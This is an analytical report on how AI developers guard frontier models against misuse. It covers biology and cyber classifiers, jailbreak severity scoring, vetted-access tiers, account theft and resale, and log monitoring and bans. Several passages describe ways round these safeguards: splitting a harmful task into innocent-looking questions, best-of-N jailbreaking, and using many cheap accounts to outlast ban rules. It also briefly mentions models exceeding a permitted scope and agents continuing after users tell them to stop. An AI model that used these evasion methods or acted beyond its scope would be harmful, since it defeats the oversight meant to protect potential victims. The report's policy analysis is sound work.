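The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". This is outside support for the company's general claim but not for the 99% figure, and it comes in Anthropic's words and without numbers.

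### Narrowing the safeguards

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi called the range of biology questions that Fable 5 blocked at launch "sometimes comically" broad. Wybitul estimated in 2025 that only 0.85% of requests to Claude had to do with pathogens, so most customers would rarely have noticed the blocks. A developer can therefore block a whole field with little effect on its average user, but a biologist loses nearly all of the product's value.

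Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company rewrote its biology classifier's constitution to list harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now interpret laboratory results for a patient or help a student with biology homework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which is now Opus 5.

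Better rules about harmless content will not resolve these remaining cases. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. A request for help with such work could equally be for a poison or a medicine, so the company relies on the separate version for vetted users.

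In cybersecurity, Anthropic changed which tasks it blocks as well as improving the classifier. Opus 5 has nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5 but, according to its system card, lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which is more often a sign of attack. A classifier can apply this rule more easily because the input shows whether a program is source code. Anthropic applied the same rule to Fable 5.1 in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the company's programming tool should see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that reduction comes from allowing a task that the old rules restricted, so the 60% figure does not measure the classifier's gain in accuracy.

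Anthropic commissioned tests of Fable 5.1 from two outside organisations and automated attacks on it from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, and its meaning depends on how Anthropic defines severity.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The Amazon report had shown that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies began to draft one, and in July Anthropic published an early version that scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

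- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it when a narrow technique, which would score low on breadth, reveals one very dangerous flaw in widely used software.

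Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The scale therefore measures how much a jailbreak adds to the danger in the world, which is useful for deciding how fast to respond, but it is a poor measure of how well a safeguard works. If another company released an equally capable model with no safeguards, the score of every jailbreak of Fable 5 would fall, even though Fable 5's classifiers had not changed.

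The results also depend on who does the comparison. If Anthropic is right that every model it tried could reproduce the Amazon demonstration, the technique provided little or no capability gain and belongs at or near the bottom of the scale. Yet the government had imposed export controls in response to the same report. A shared scale could settle such a disagreement only if someone other than the developer also tested what weaker models can do.

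### Why filters remain incomplete

Better training data and thresholds cannot make a filter catch every attempt at misuse. A person can divide a harmful task into questions that each look ordinary, as in Wybitul's example of the vaccine researcher, and a filter that checks each question separately may block none of them. Wybitul also cites research on how attackers can exploit the gap in ability between a model and its filter, which is often weaker because it has to work quickly.

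Developers generally accept this and reply that a filter only has to make misuse slow and expensive. Anthropic defends Fable 5's classifiers on these grounds, and the published tests give some idea of how long jailbreaking takes. Finding a universal jailbreak against the original pair of classifiers took an average of 27 hours. Bounty participants found only one against the single classifier, and it took 100 hours.

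Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two techniques that disguise requests and answers. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one technique and to 32% with the other. They expect attackers to find methods that degrade the answers less.

Sharma and colleagues argue that such obstacles add up for a beginner who needs help with every step of a long process. Based on their most successful tester's results, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step. If a process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. The researchers call their model illustrative. The obstacles matter much less for an expert who is stuck on one step and still has a 60% chance of getting an answer. In cybersecurity, an attacker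 may need only one working exploit.

A jailbreak also has to be found only once, because others can use the technique as soon as it is published or sold. The one serious jailbreak of the 2026 system took 30 hours to find. Anthropic took 18 days in June to go from the government's order to announcing the new classifier, and it had switched the model off for everyone during that time. A 30-hour delay therefore helps only if the developer can detect and stop anyone using a jailbreak before a new classifier is ready.

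## Restricting access by who the user is

Suppose a bank hires a penetration tester to attack its login server, and a criminal plans to attack the same server. Both ask a model for the same working exploit in the same words. However much a classifier improves, it will give both requests the same score because their text is identical. The two people differ in who they are, whom they work for, what they want, and whether the bank has given permission. Developers therefore run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards.

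### The argument for access controls

Wybitul makes the case for such programmes in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. The argument has four premises.

1. For some requests, whether an answer does harm depends on who asks and why.
2. A safeguard that reads only the conversation cannot establish either.
3. Checks outside the conversation, such as identity documents, proof of affiliation and government certificates, supply context that is hard to fake.
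4. The developer can recognise which answers belong to a restricted category and look up whether the user has the credential for it.

The developer should therefore answer these requests only for users with the right credential. In Wybitul's biology example, anyone can get basic facts. Users who want protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR have to show identification, and users who ask about viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. An online identity check costs under $2 per user and serves mainly to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. An attacker who splits a harmful task into ordinary-looking questions would still need a credential for the restricted ones.

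The argument works best for requests that the developer already refuses. Users who skip verification are refused as before, while those who pass get access. Safety need not suffer if the check keeps out nearly all attackers. For requests that the developer currently answers, verification makes extra work for honest users, and Wybitul accepts that in many fields the developer may prefer to leave access open.

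The fourth premise depends on a classifier, and classifiers make errors. Wybitul suggests an alternative in which each restricted topic has its own module inside the model, and the server checks the user's credential whenever that module becomes active. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge stored in it. Roland and colleagues have since built topic modules in small models, but an operator turns those modules on and off, so nobody has yet shown that a module's activity can trigger a reliable check.

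The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a passport shows who somebody is but not why they are asking.

### What a provider can verify

Identity is the easiest thing to check about a user. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applicant must show an original passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also verifies identity and requires individual applicants to use a hardware security key, a small device that uses a stored secret to answer a challenge from the login page. The secret never leaves the device, so a thief can't steal it with a fake login page. The identity check ties the account to a person when they apply, and the key is evidence that later logins come from somebody holding that person's device.

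Public records can confirm much about an employer. Anthropic asks for an organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and only an administrator of the organisation's account may apply. A firm that wants to use Claude for penetration testing also needs a credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or credit for a recent entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs at least a year in business, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A criminal group could register a company and wait a year, but the other evidence would be harder to fake.

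A public record of security work seems to help applicants get approved. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude blocked a researcher's work under an earlier version of Anthropic's programme, and that Anthropic approved the researcher's application within three hours. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic looks for published work tied to a specific organisation, but this is one practitioner's guess from early cases.

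No one keeps a register that a provider could use to check an applicant's purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask applicants to describe their work, and OpenAI also relies on legal attestations. Anthropic prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent", but an attacker can comply by leaving their intent unstated. In practice, a provider has to infer purpose from the applicant's employer and past work.

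Authority over the target is easier to prove, because a penetration tester normally has a contract or written permission from the system's owner. However, the companies mostly take the customer's word for it. OpenAI's rules allow vetted customers to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic requires customers' in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Neither rule requires proof of authority over each target before the model helps. Stricter checks are possible in some cases. For example, customers who use Claude through a cloud provider must run a command to show Anthropic that they administer the cloud account.

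OpenAI also trains its models to stay within the limits that a user sets. It tested its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on hacking tasks in which a vulnerable service was outside the permitted scope. Without special safety instructions, the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. This is good protection against a model exceeding its scope during a legitimate test, but a criminal can get around it by listing a bank's server as in scope.

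Limits on the network also depend on the customer's honesty. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that customers must contain a model's actions themselves, because enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". An honest customer can do this with ordinary code, but a dishonest one controls the same infrastructure and can let the model reach its target.

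### OpenAI's Blue and Red levels

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April it added a security model called GPT-5.4-Cyber and promised broad access for verified defenders, while Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview to a small group, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds authorized attacks, including penetration testing and exploit development.

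OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains how the two levels, Blue and Red, worked when they began in August. Outer safeguards screened requests to the general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also learned to refuse some itself. Blue removed the outer safeguards, while Red gave customers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to refuse less often.

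OpenAI tested both on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. Sol completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Sol's own training therefore accounted for nearly all its refusals of these requests. OpenAI chose the kind of request Red is meant for, so the result is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with everyday defence. Although GPT-5.6-Cyber was more willing to help, it scored lower than Sol on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws.

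The safeguards now depend on both the customer's level and the model. OpenAI gives these settings for some of its current models.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
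| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

The code that applies this table can be as exact as the reporting tool's export check. Approval takes effect only once an administrator enables Daybreak for a user or project. In the Codex app, OpenAI's programming tool, the user must also switch it on. Otherwise, the standard safeguards apply.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November 2026, is a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. It scored 48.5% on a test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Most of the evidence for its skill comes from OpenAI, but Mozilla, the maker of Firefox,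 gave a high severity rating to 81 flaws the model found.

For now, only selected Red customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, including security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, though OpenAI plans to extend it to all Red customers within weeks. By default, API requests must come from approved networks. Even these customers get only limited help with tasks that could severely harm critical infrastructure.

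### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic's Project Glasswing opened Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, while its original Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic merged the two programmes in October 2026 into one with three levels, all of which include Mythos.

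| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

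Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government review new applicants for this level together. Some requests remain forbidden at every level, including requests for help with mass destruction of data or extortion.

The bank's penetration testing firm would need two approvals from Anthropic, Red Team Access for the attack and a separate approval for external use because the work is for a client. Under the usual arrangement, the firm's staff operate Claude, and the bank receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Individual testers cannot get Red Team Access, and OpenAI does not accept individual applications for Red either.

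Anthropic tested the levels on ten multi-stage hacking challenges. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times under each level's safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and 34 succeeded.

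That is a success rate of 68%, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a rate of 67.6% for the model with no safeguards. Red Team Access still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but the safeguards had no measurable effect on these challenges. Once an organisation has this level of access, the restriction therefore depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic admitted the right people. A vetting mistake matters less for Defense Access, which still depends heavily on the classifiers.

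### Separate permissions for cybersecurity and biology

An organisation with Specialized Access for cybersecurity doesn't automatically get Anthropic's full help in biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers apply for advanced capabilities in their field.

The levels therefore do not form one ladder from least to most trusted. In outline, a developer's record of permissions might look like this.

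```python
PERMISSIONS = {
    "bank_security_team": {"cyber": "defense",  "biology": "standard"},
    "testing_firm":       {"cyber": "red_team", "biology": "standard"},
    "vaccine_lab":        {"cyber": "standard", "biology": "approved"},
}
```

The testing firm has more access than the bank's security team, but neither the firm nor the vaccine laboratory has more access overall than the other. With four settings for cybersecurity (no approval and the three levels) and two for biology, there are eight possible combinations. The permissions are separate because a record of responsible penetration testing doesn't show that somebody can safely handle a virus, and a biosafety certificate gives no authority over a bank's servers. Separate permissions also limit the damage from a stolen account, since the thief gets access only to the subject the account's owner needed.

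### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a few carefully chosen organisations, but ordinary access control failed to keep other people out. Outsiders reached the model through a contractor's environment in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web reported a breach by data-labelling contractors, which may be the same incident.

A conventional program with the same access controls would have been equally exposed, because the failure did not depend on the model being probabilistic. The outsiders reached the model without having to find a lucky wording or make a classifier misjudge a request. Careful vetting therefore provides little protection unless the developer and its contractors also secure every other way to reach the model.

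### Stolen accounts and insiders

Someone who steals a vetted user's account receives the trust given to that user. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If 5,000 people had access, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year, the chance of at least one such loss that year would be about 99%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a large programme has to expect some stolen accounts.

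The companies try to make stolen credentials less useful. OpenAI turns off passwords and text-message codes for individual Daybreak users and requires them to log in with a hardware key or similar method. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Malware on a vetted user's computer could still send requests after the user has logged in.

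Resale is harder to prevent because the account's owner cooperates. Both companies forbid customers to pass their access on without approval, but a customer could run a program that accepts requests from strangers and sends them on from an approved network with a valid login. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users limit how many colleagues a customer can enrol, but not how many people can send requests through one account. The companies must rely mainly on monitoring to detect resale.

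An insider, such as an employee of a genuine testing firm, does not need stolen or resold access, and may pass every check and then attack somebody for money. Anthropic requires organisations with Red Team Access to carry out background checks, but these cover only a person's past. Verification also gives investigators a named person they can find, which should deter many employees but will do less to deter somebody protected by a foreign government.

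Wybitul's argument is also the best available reply to the objection that nobody can verify a user's purpose. It requires only that verifying who users are deters most attackers who would otherwise use the model, even if the provider doesn't know what each user intends. The provider can also still block requests that hardly any honest user needs. However, deterring most attackers is not enough for a capability so dangerous that a single misuse would be a catastrophe.

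### Defenders left outside

Strict vetting also excludes honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply and ten of them are attackers. A lenient check that rejects 80% of attackers and 2% of honest applicants would admit an average of two attackers and turn away about 200 honest applicants. A strict check that rejects 95% of attackers and 20% of honest applicants would admit an average of 0.5 attackers and turn away about 2,000 honest applicants. Which check is better depends on how much harm an attacker could do with the model and how much harm the rejected honest applicants would have used it to prevent.

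Vetting probably excludes some kinds of defenders more than others. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that it protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on cannot. The maintainers of these projects then receive reports of the flaws that other people's models find. Wybitul notes that a researcher may also live in a country where the required certificate does not exist, and suggests that providers review such cases by hand.

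The current programmes answer part of this objection. Open-source maintainers and independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources. Defenders can also get help indirectly, since OpenAI lets vetted security companies use its models in products and services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). But individuals, however skilled, still cannot apply for the levels that allow penetration testing.

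Some defenders with access complain that it is too limited. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers think Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Identity checks cannot stop attackers from using those models. The complaint is stronger if open-weight models are nearly as capable as the restricted ones, because vetting then mostly inconveniences defenders. If open-weight models lag far behind, vetting keeps attackers from something valuable.

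Slow approval can also leave defenders without access during an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Goller says that the people responding to the attack could not use frontier models, and credits Blue with closing that gap. But Blue closes it only for defenders who already have approval, because even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is a long wait during a break-in.

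### Who decides

These programmes give a few companies power over other people's work. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which security firms may use their strongest tools, and both also sell their own security products. One of OpenAI's criteria is an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves it a lot of discretion. Buying from OpenAI does not guarantee access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

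In the companies' defence, they run the servers, know the models best, can act quickly and may be liable for misuse. Anthropic also publishes what evidence it wants from each kind of applicant, which gives outsiders some basis for questioning a decision. But a rejected firm may lose clients to a competitor that Anthropic or OpenAI approved.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, should sort AI systems into tiers and set the conditions for using each one. They argue that developers can decide quickly but without independent checks, while fixed legal thresholds have authority but are too coarse and slow to change. Under their proposal, companies with a commercial interest in the rules would no longer set them. However, nobody has tried this design, and somebody would still have to judge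 thousands of individual applicants.

A public body also would not solve the privacy problem that Wybitul identifies. Any system that links real names to requests creates a record of who asked about which weaknesses, and that record would be worth stealing. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and usage analysis that conceals users' identities, but investigators need those identities when something goes wrong.

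## Monitoring use and withdrawing access

A customer can pass every identity check and then resell access to strangers, and a thief can take over an honest customer's account. Developers try to catch both through monitoring, which means recording what customers ask and what the model answers, then searching those records for signs of misuse. Monitoring covers many exchanges together, usually after the customer has the answers, whereas a classifier checks one exchange while it is under way. A developer that finds signs of misuse can close the account.

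Some misuse shows up only in this wider view. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A classifier that passes one variation has made a small mistake, but anyone who reads the whole series can tell what the user was doing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also lists people who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research, and AI agents that keep working after the user tells them to stop.

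Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company saw in 2026 involved stolen credentials of business customers. A login check doesn't stop the thief, whose login is valid, but a sudden change in how the account is used is a warning sign. For example, an account used for months to review a bank's payment code might be used one night to ask about a power company's network.

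### From a log to a ban

For the Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, Anthropic set out the following procedure in June 2026.

1. The server stores every prompt and answer for 30 days.
2. Automated systems search the stored material and flag possible misuse.
3. One of a small group of approved reviewers may read what the systems have flagged. Nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations by default, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records each time one of them does.
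4. If the reviewer finds a violation, Anthropic can limit the account or close it.

After 30 days the system deletes the stored material, except for flagged conversations and anything the law requires Anthropic to keep.

Human review guards against wrongful bans. Suppose a developer instead closed every account automatically at its third flag, and the developer's classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless requests. A programmer who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have an 88% chance of losing the account. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.05%, the chance would fall to 1.4%, but a service with millions of users would still ban many people wrongly. In practice, the burden would also be uneven, because security engineers would collect far more flags than novelists.

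Besides using the records for bans, Anthropic wants them to help it discover new jailbreaks and find harmless requests that its classifiers block by mistake. In principle, a developer that learns of a jailbreak could search the past 30 days of records for other people who used it.

Monitoring matters most where a developer has removed the other safeguards. When introducing Daybreak Red, its access level for authorized attacks, OpenAI said it would closely monitor and supervise how organisations used it, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

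### The price of a new account

A ban achieves less when the attacker can easily get another account. Suppose a filter catches and flags 99% of an attacker's attempts, the attempts are independent, and the attacker needs only one success. Without bans, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, the same as against the model that refuses 99 times out of 100.

Now suppose the developer closes the account at its third flag. The attacker fails only if the filter catches each of the first three attempts, which has a probability of 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or 97%, so the chance of success falls to about 3%. An attacker with 100 accounts, however, fails only if the filter catches 300 attempts in a row. That has a probability of 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 5%, so the chance of success rises back to about 95%.

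In general, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*km*</sup>

where *q* is the share of attempts that the filter misses, *k* is the number of flags that closes an account, and *m* is the number of accounts.

| Accounts | Rule | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No bans, 100 attempts | 63% |
| 1 | Closed at its third flag | 3% |
| 100 | Each closed at its own third flag | 95% |
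| 100, which the developer has linked | All closed at the third flag on any of them | 3% |

Under the three-flag rule, an attacker would need about 34 accounts on average for one success. These would cost about $170 in total if each account cost $5 to set up, but about $170,000 if each required $5,000 worth of forged documents and company registrations. Identity checks therefore make bans more effective even when they don't reveal a user's purpose.

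The last row of the table shows that a developer can also make bans effective by working out which accounts belong to the same person. The developer then does not need to make each account expensive, because banning one account means banning all of that person's accounts.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it with much better odds than 1 in 100, but each reuse gives the developer another example to recognise.

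### The distillation campaigns

The best-documented test of monitoring and bans involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities this way. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so most of the work went through resellers. The table gives Anthropic's account of each campaign.

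| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence for who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

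These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as such. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms, but it doesn't name those companies, and its announcement contains no network addresses or account records that an outsider could check. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on AI chips, a policy it already supported. The announcement is more convincing about the limits of Anthropic's defences, since the company gains little from admitting that somebody took 13 million answers.

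Anthropic detected the campaigns from patterns across many requests, since a single request could look ordinary. It describes a typical prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which many honest customers might also write. Anthropic looked for variations of one prompt that arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all directed at the same narrow skill. With DeepSeek, it also noticed that accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active at coordinated times.

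Detecting this requires comparing requests, to find content that is repetitive and unusually valuable as training data, and comparing accounts, to find shared payments, addresses or timing. Neither comparison is conclusive alone, because a company testing its own product may send the same prompt thousands of times, and a university's accounts may share a payment method and a network. An innocent explanation is much less likely when both patterns appear together.

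### Why detection came late

The 16 million exchanges average roughly 700 per account, which a busy programmer could send. A monitor that flagged accounts with more than 1,000 suspicious requests would have missed the average account. The pattern existed only across accounts and became clear only after they had sent enough requests.

By then the companies had much of what they wanted. Anthropic considers about 10,000 transcripts enough for a successful copy, and to stop MiniMax at that point it would have had to recognise the campaign within its first 0.1%. Anthropic did detect the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and says this gave it an unprecedented view of such a campaign. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement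 how soon after detecting the campaign it closed the accounts, or how many of the exchanges came after detection.

Bans alone did not end the campaigns either. Anthropic writes that when it banned one account, a new one took its place, and that a single reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. This matches the third row of the table on bans, but with far more accounts. In response, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts, and built tools to detect coordination between accounts. It also began sharing technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers, because the same networks used several routes to Claude and also resold other companies' models.

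A late ban still has some value against distillation. MiniMax collected 13 million transcripts, presumably because more transcripts make a better copy, and an account closed halfway through a campaign supplies no more. The copier also loses access to the next model, which matters because models go out of date within months.

### Thirty days of customers' data

This kind of monitoring requires the developer to store what its customers write. Many businesses had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and answers after processing them. Classifiers can still check each exchange under this arrangement, but nobody can compare exchanges later.

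On 9 June 2026, Anthropic made 30-day data retention a condition of using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform. The company promised to use the data only for safety and not to train models on it. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Businesses with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older models, but not in any workspace with access to the new ones. On Microsoft's cloud, they had to set up a separate subscription.

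*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Banks, hospitals and law firms also objected, because many of them must follow rules about who may hold or see their clients' information. Where those rules bar outsiders from holding the data at all, a promise that Anthropic's staff will rarely look at it is not enough.

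Customers who used Claude through a cloud provider also had to find out whether Anthropic or the cloud provider held the retained records, and which of them could read them. Many businesses use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft so that their data stays with a company they have already approved. In a forum thread copied on the site Hacker Neus, a user quotes Amazon's launch announcement as warning customers that their data will leave Amazon's security boundary once they accept retention. By July, Anthropic was telling customers of Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, that retained data stays in Amazon's cloud. The terms may have changed in between.

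The location also matters for detection. The distillation networks reached Claude both directly and through cloud platforms. If each provider examined only its own records, a large campaign could look like several small customers.

### Keeping the records with the customer

OpenAI took advantage of the discontent by announcing a system called Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's policy. The records stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, OpenAI learns its category and severity but does not get the text. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can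 appeal by sharing the relevant conversations.

Anthropic changed course two weeks later. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Flags go to the customer, whose own staff review them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

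This arrangement, in which the customer receives the warnings, suits a bank whose employee misuses the model or whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to know and can act at once. It works poorly when the customer itself is dishonest. OpenAI's design handles that case better, because OpenAI learns at least the category and severity of the suspected misuse and can close the account. But OpenAI must decide whether to do so without reading the conversation, which makes false alarms harder to recognise unless the customer cooperates. Neither company's announcement explains how its system would link accounts belonging to different customers, which is how the distillation campaigns were exposed.

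Anthropic planned to make its system broadly available in the autumn, and until then it allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. In June it had argued that models this capable required monitoring across many requests, but it accepted a temporary gap in that monitoring for these customers. The risk may be small if they are mostly large, well-known businesses, but if someone used a key stolen from one of them, that would be the kind of misuse that Anthropic says is hard to detect without records.

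OpenAI avoids this gap for its strongest security model. According to its help page, approval for Daybreak does not include zero retention, and a GPT-6 Cyber project with zero retention must also set up Private Safety Processing.

### Training on security researchers' sessions

A developer that holds such records may want to use them for other purposes. In late October 2026, OpenAI told members of Daybreak that from 29 November it would train its models on Daybreak Blue sessions from personal accounts, even if the user had switched off training. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, reports that OpenAI said the purpose was to improve safeguards against cyber misuse, and that it exempted business customers.

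Individual members had particular reason to feel misled. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) explains that, to join Daybreak, they had to turn on account protections that also switched off training on their data. The sessions can contain clients' code, trial attacks and unrepaired flaws. A model trained on such a flaw might later help somebody else find it. OpenAI had not said whether it would filter out such findings, how long it would keep the sessions, or whether people would read them.

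Some researchers said they would leave the programme. OpenAI then sent a second message promising a way to opt out, but did not explain how it would work. Its first message had also announced that individuals would lose API access to Daybreak Blue from 20 November. To keep it, they had to move to a business account, which the training plan did not cover.

OpenAI's stated purpose is reasonable, because real defensive work is the best material for training a classifier to recognise it. But monitoring depends on customers accepting it. Security researchers who do not trust a provider with their findings can switch to open-weight models, whose developers do not record how they are used, and the provider then loses the examples it wanted.

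### Answers already given

The most serious objection to monitoring is that it detects misuse without preventing it, since closing an account does not take back an answer. How much this matters depends on how many answers the misuse requires. Suppose that after each answer, monitoring has a 20% chance of closing an attacker's account before the next one. An attacker who needs ten answers has a 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 13%, chance of getting them all, because the account must survive nine checks, while an attacker who needs only one answer always gets it. Monitoring is therefore a real obstacle to a long intrusion or a large distillation campaign, but it does almost nothing to stop someone who wants a single working exploit.

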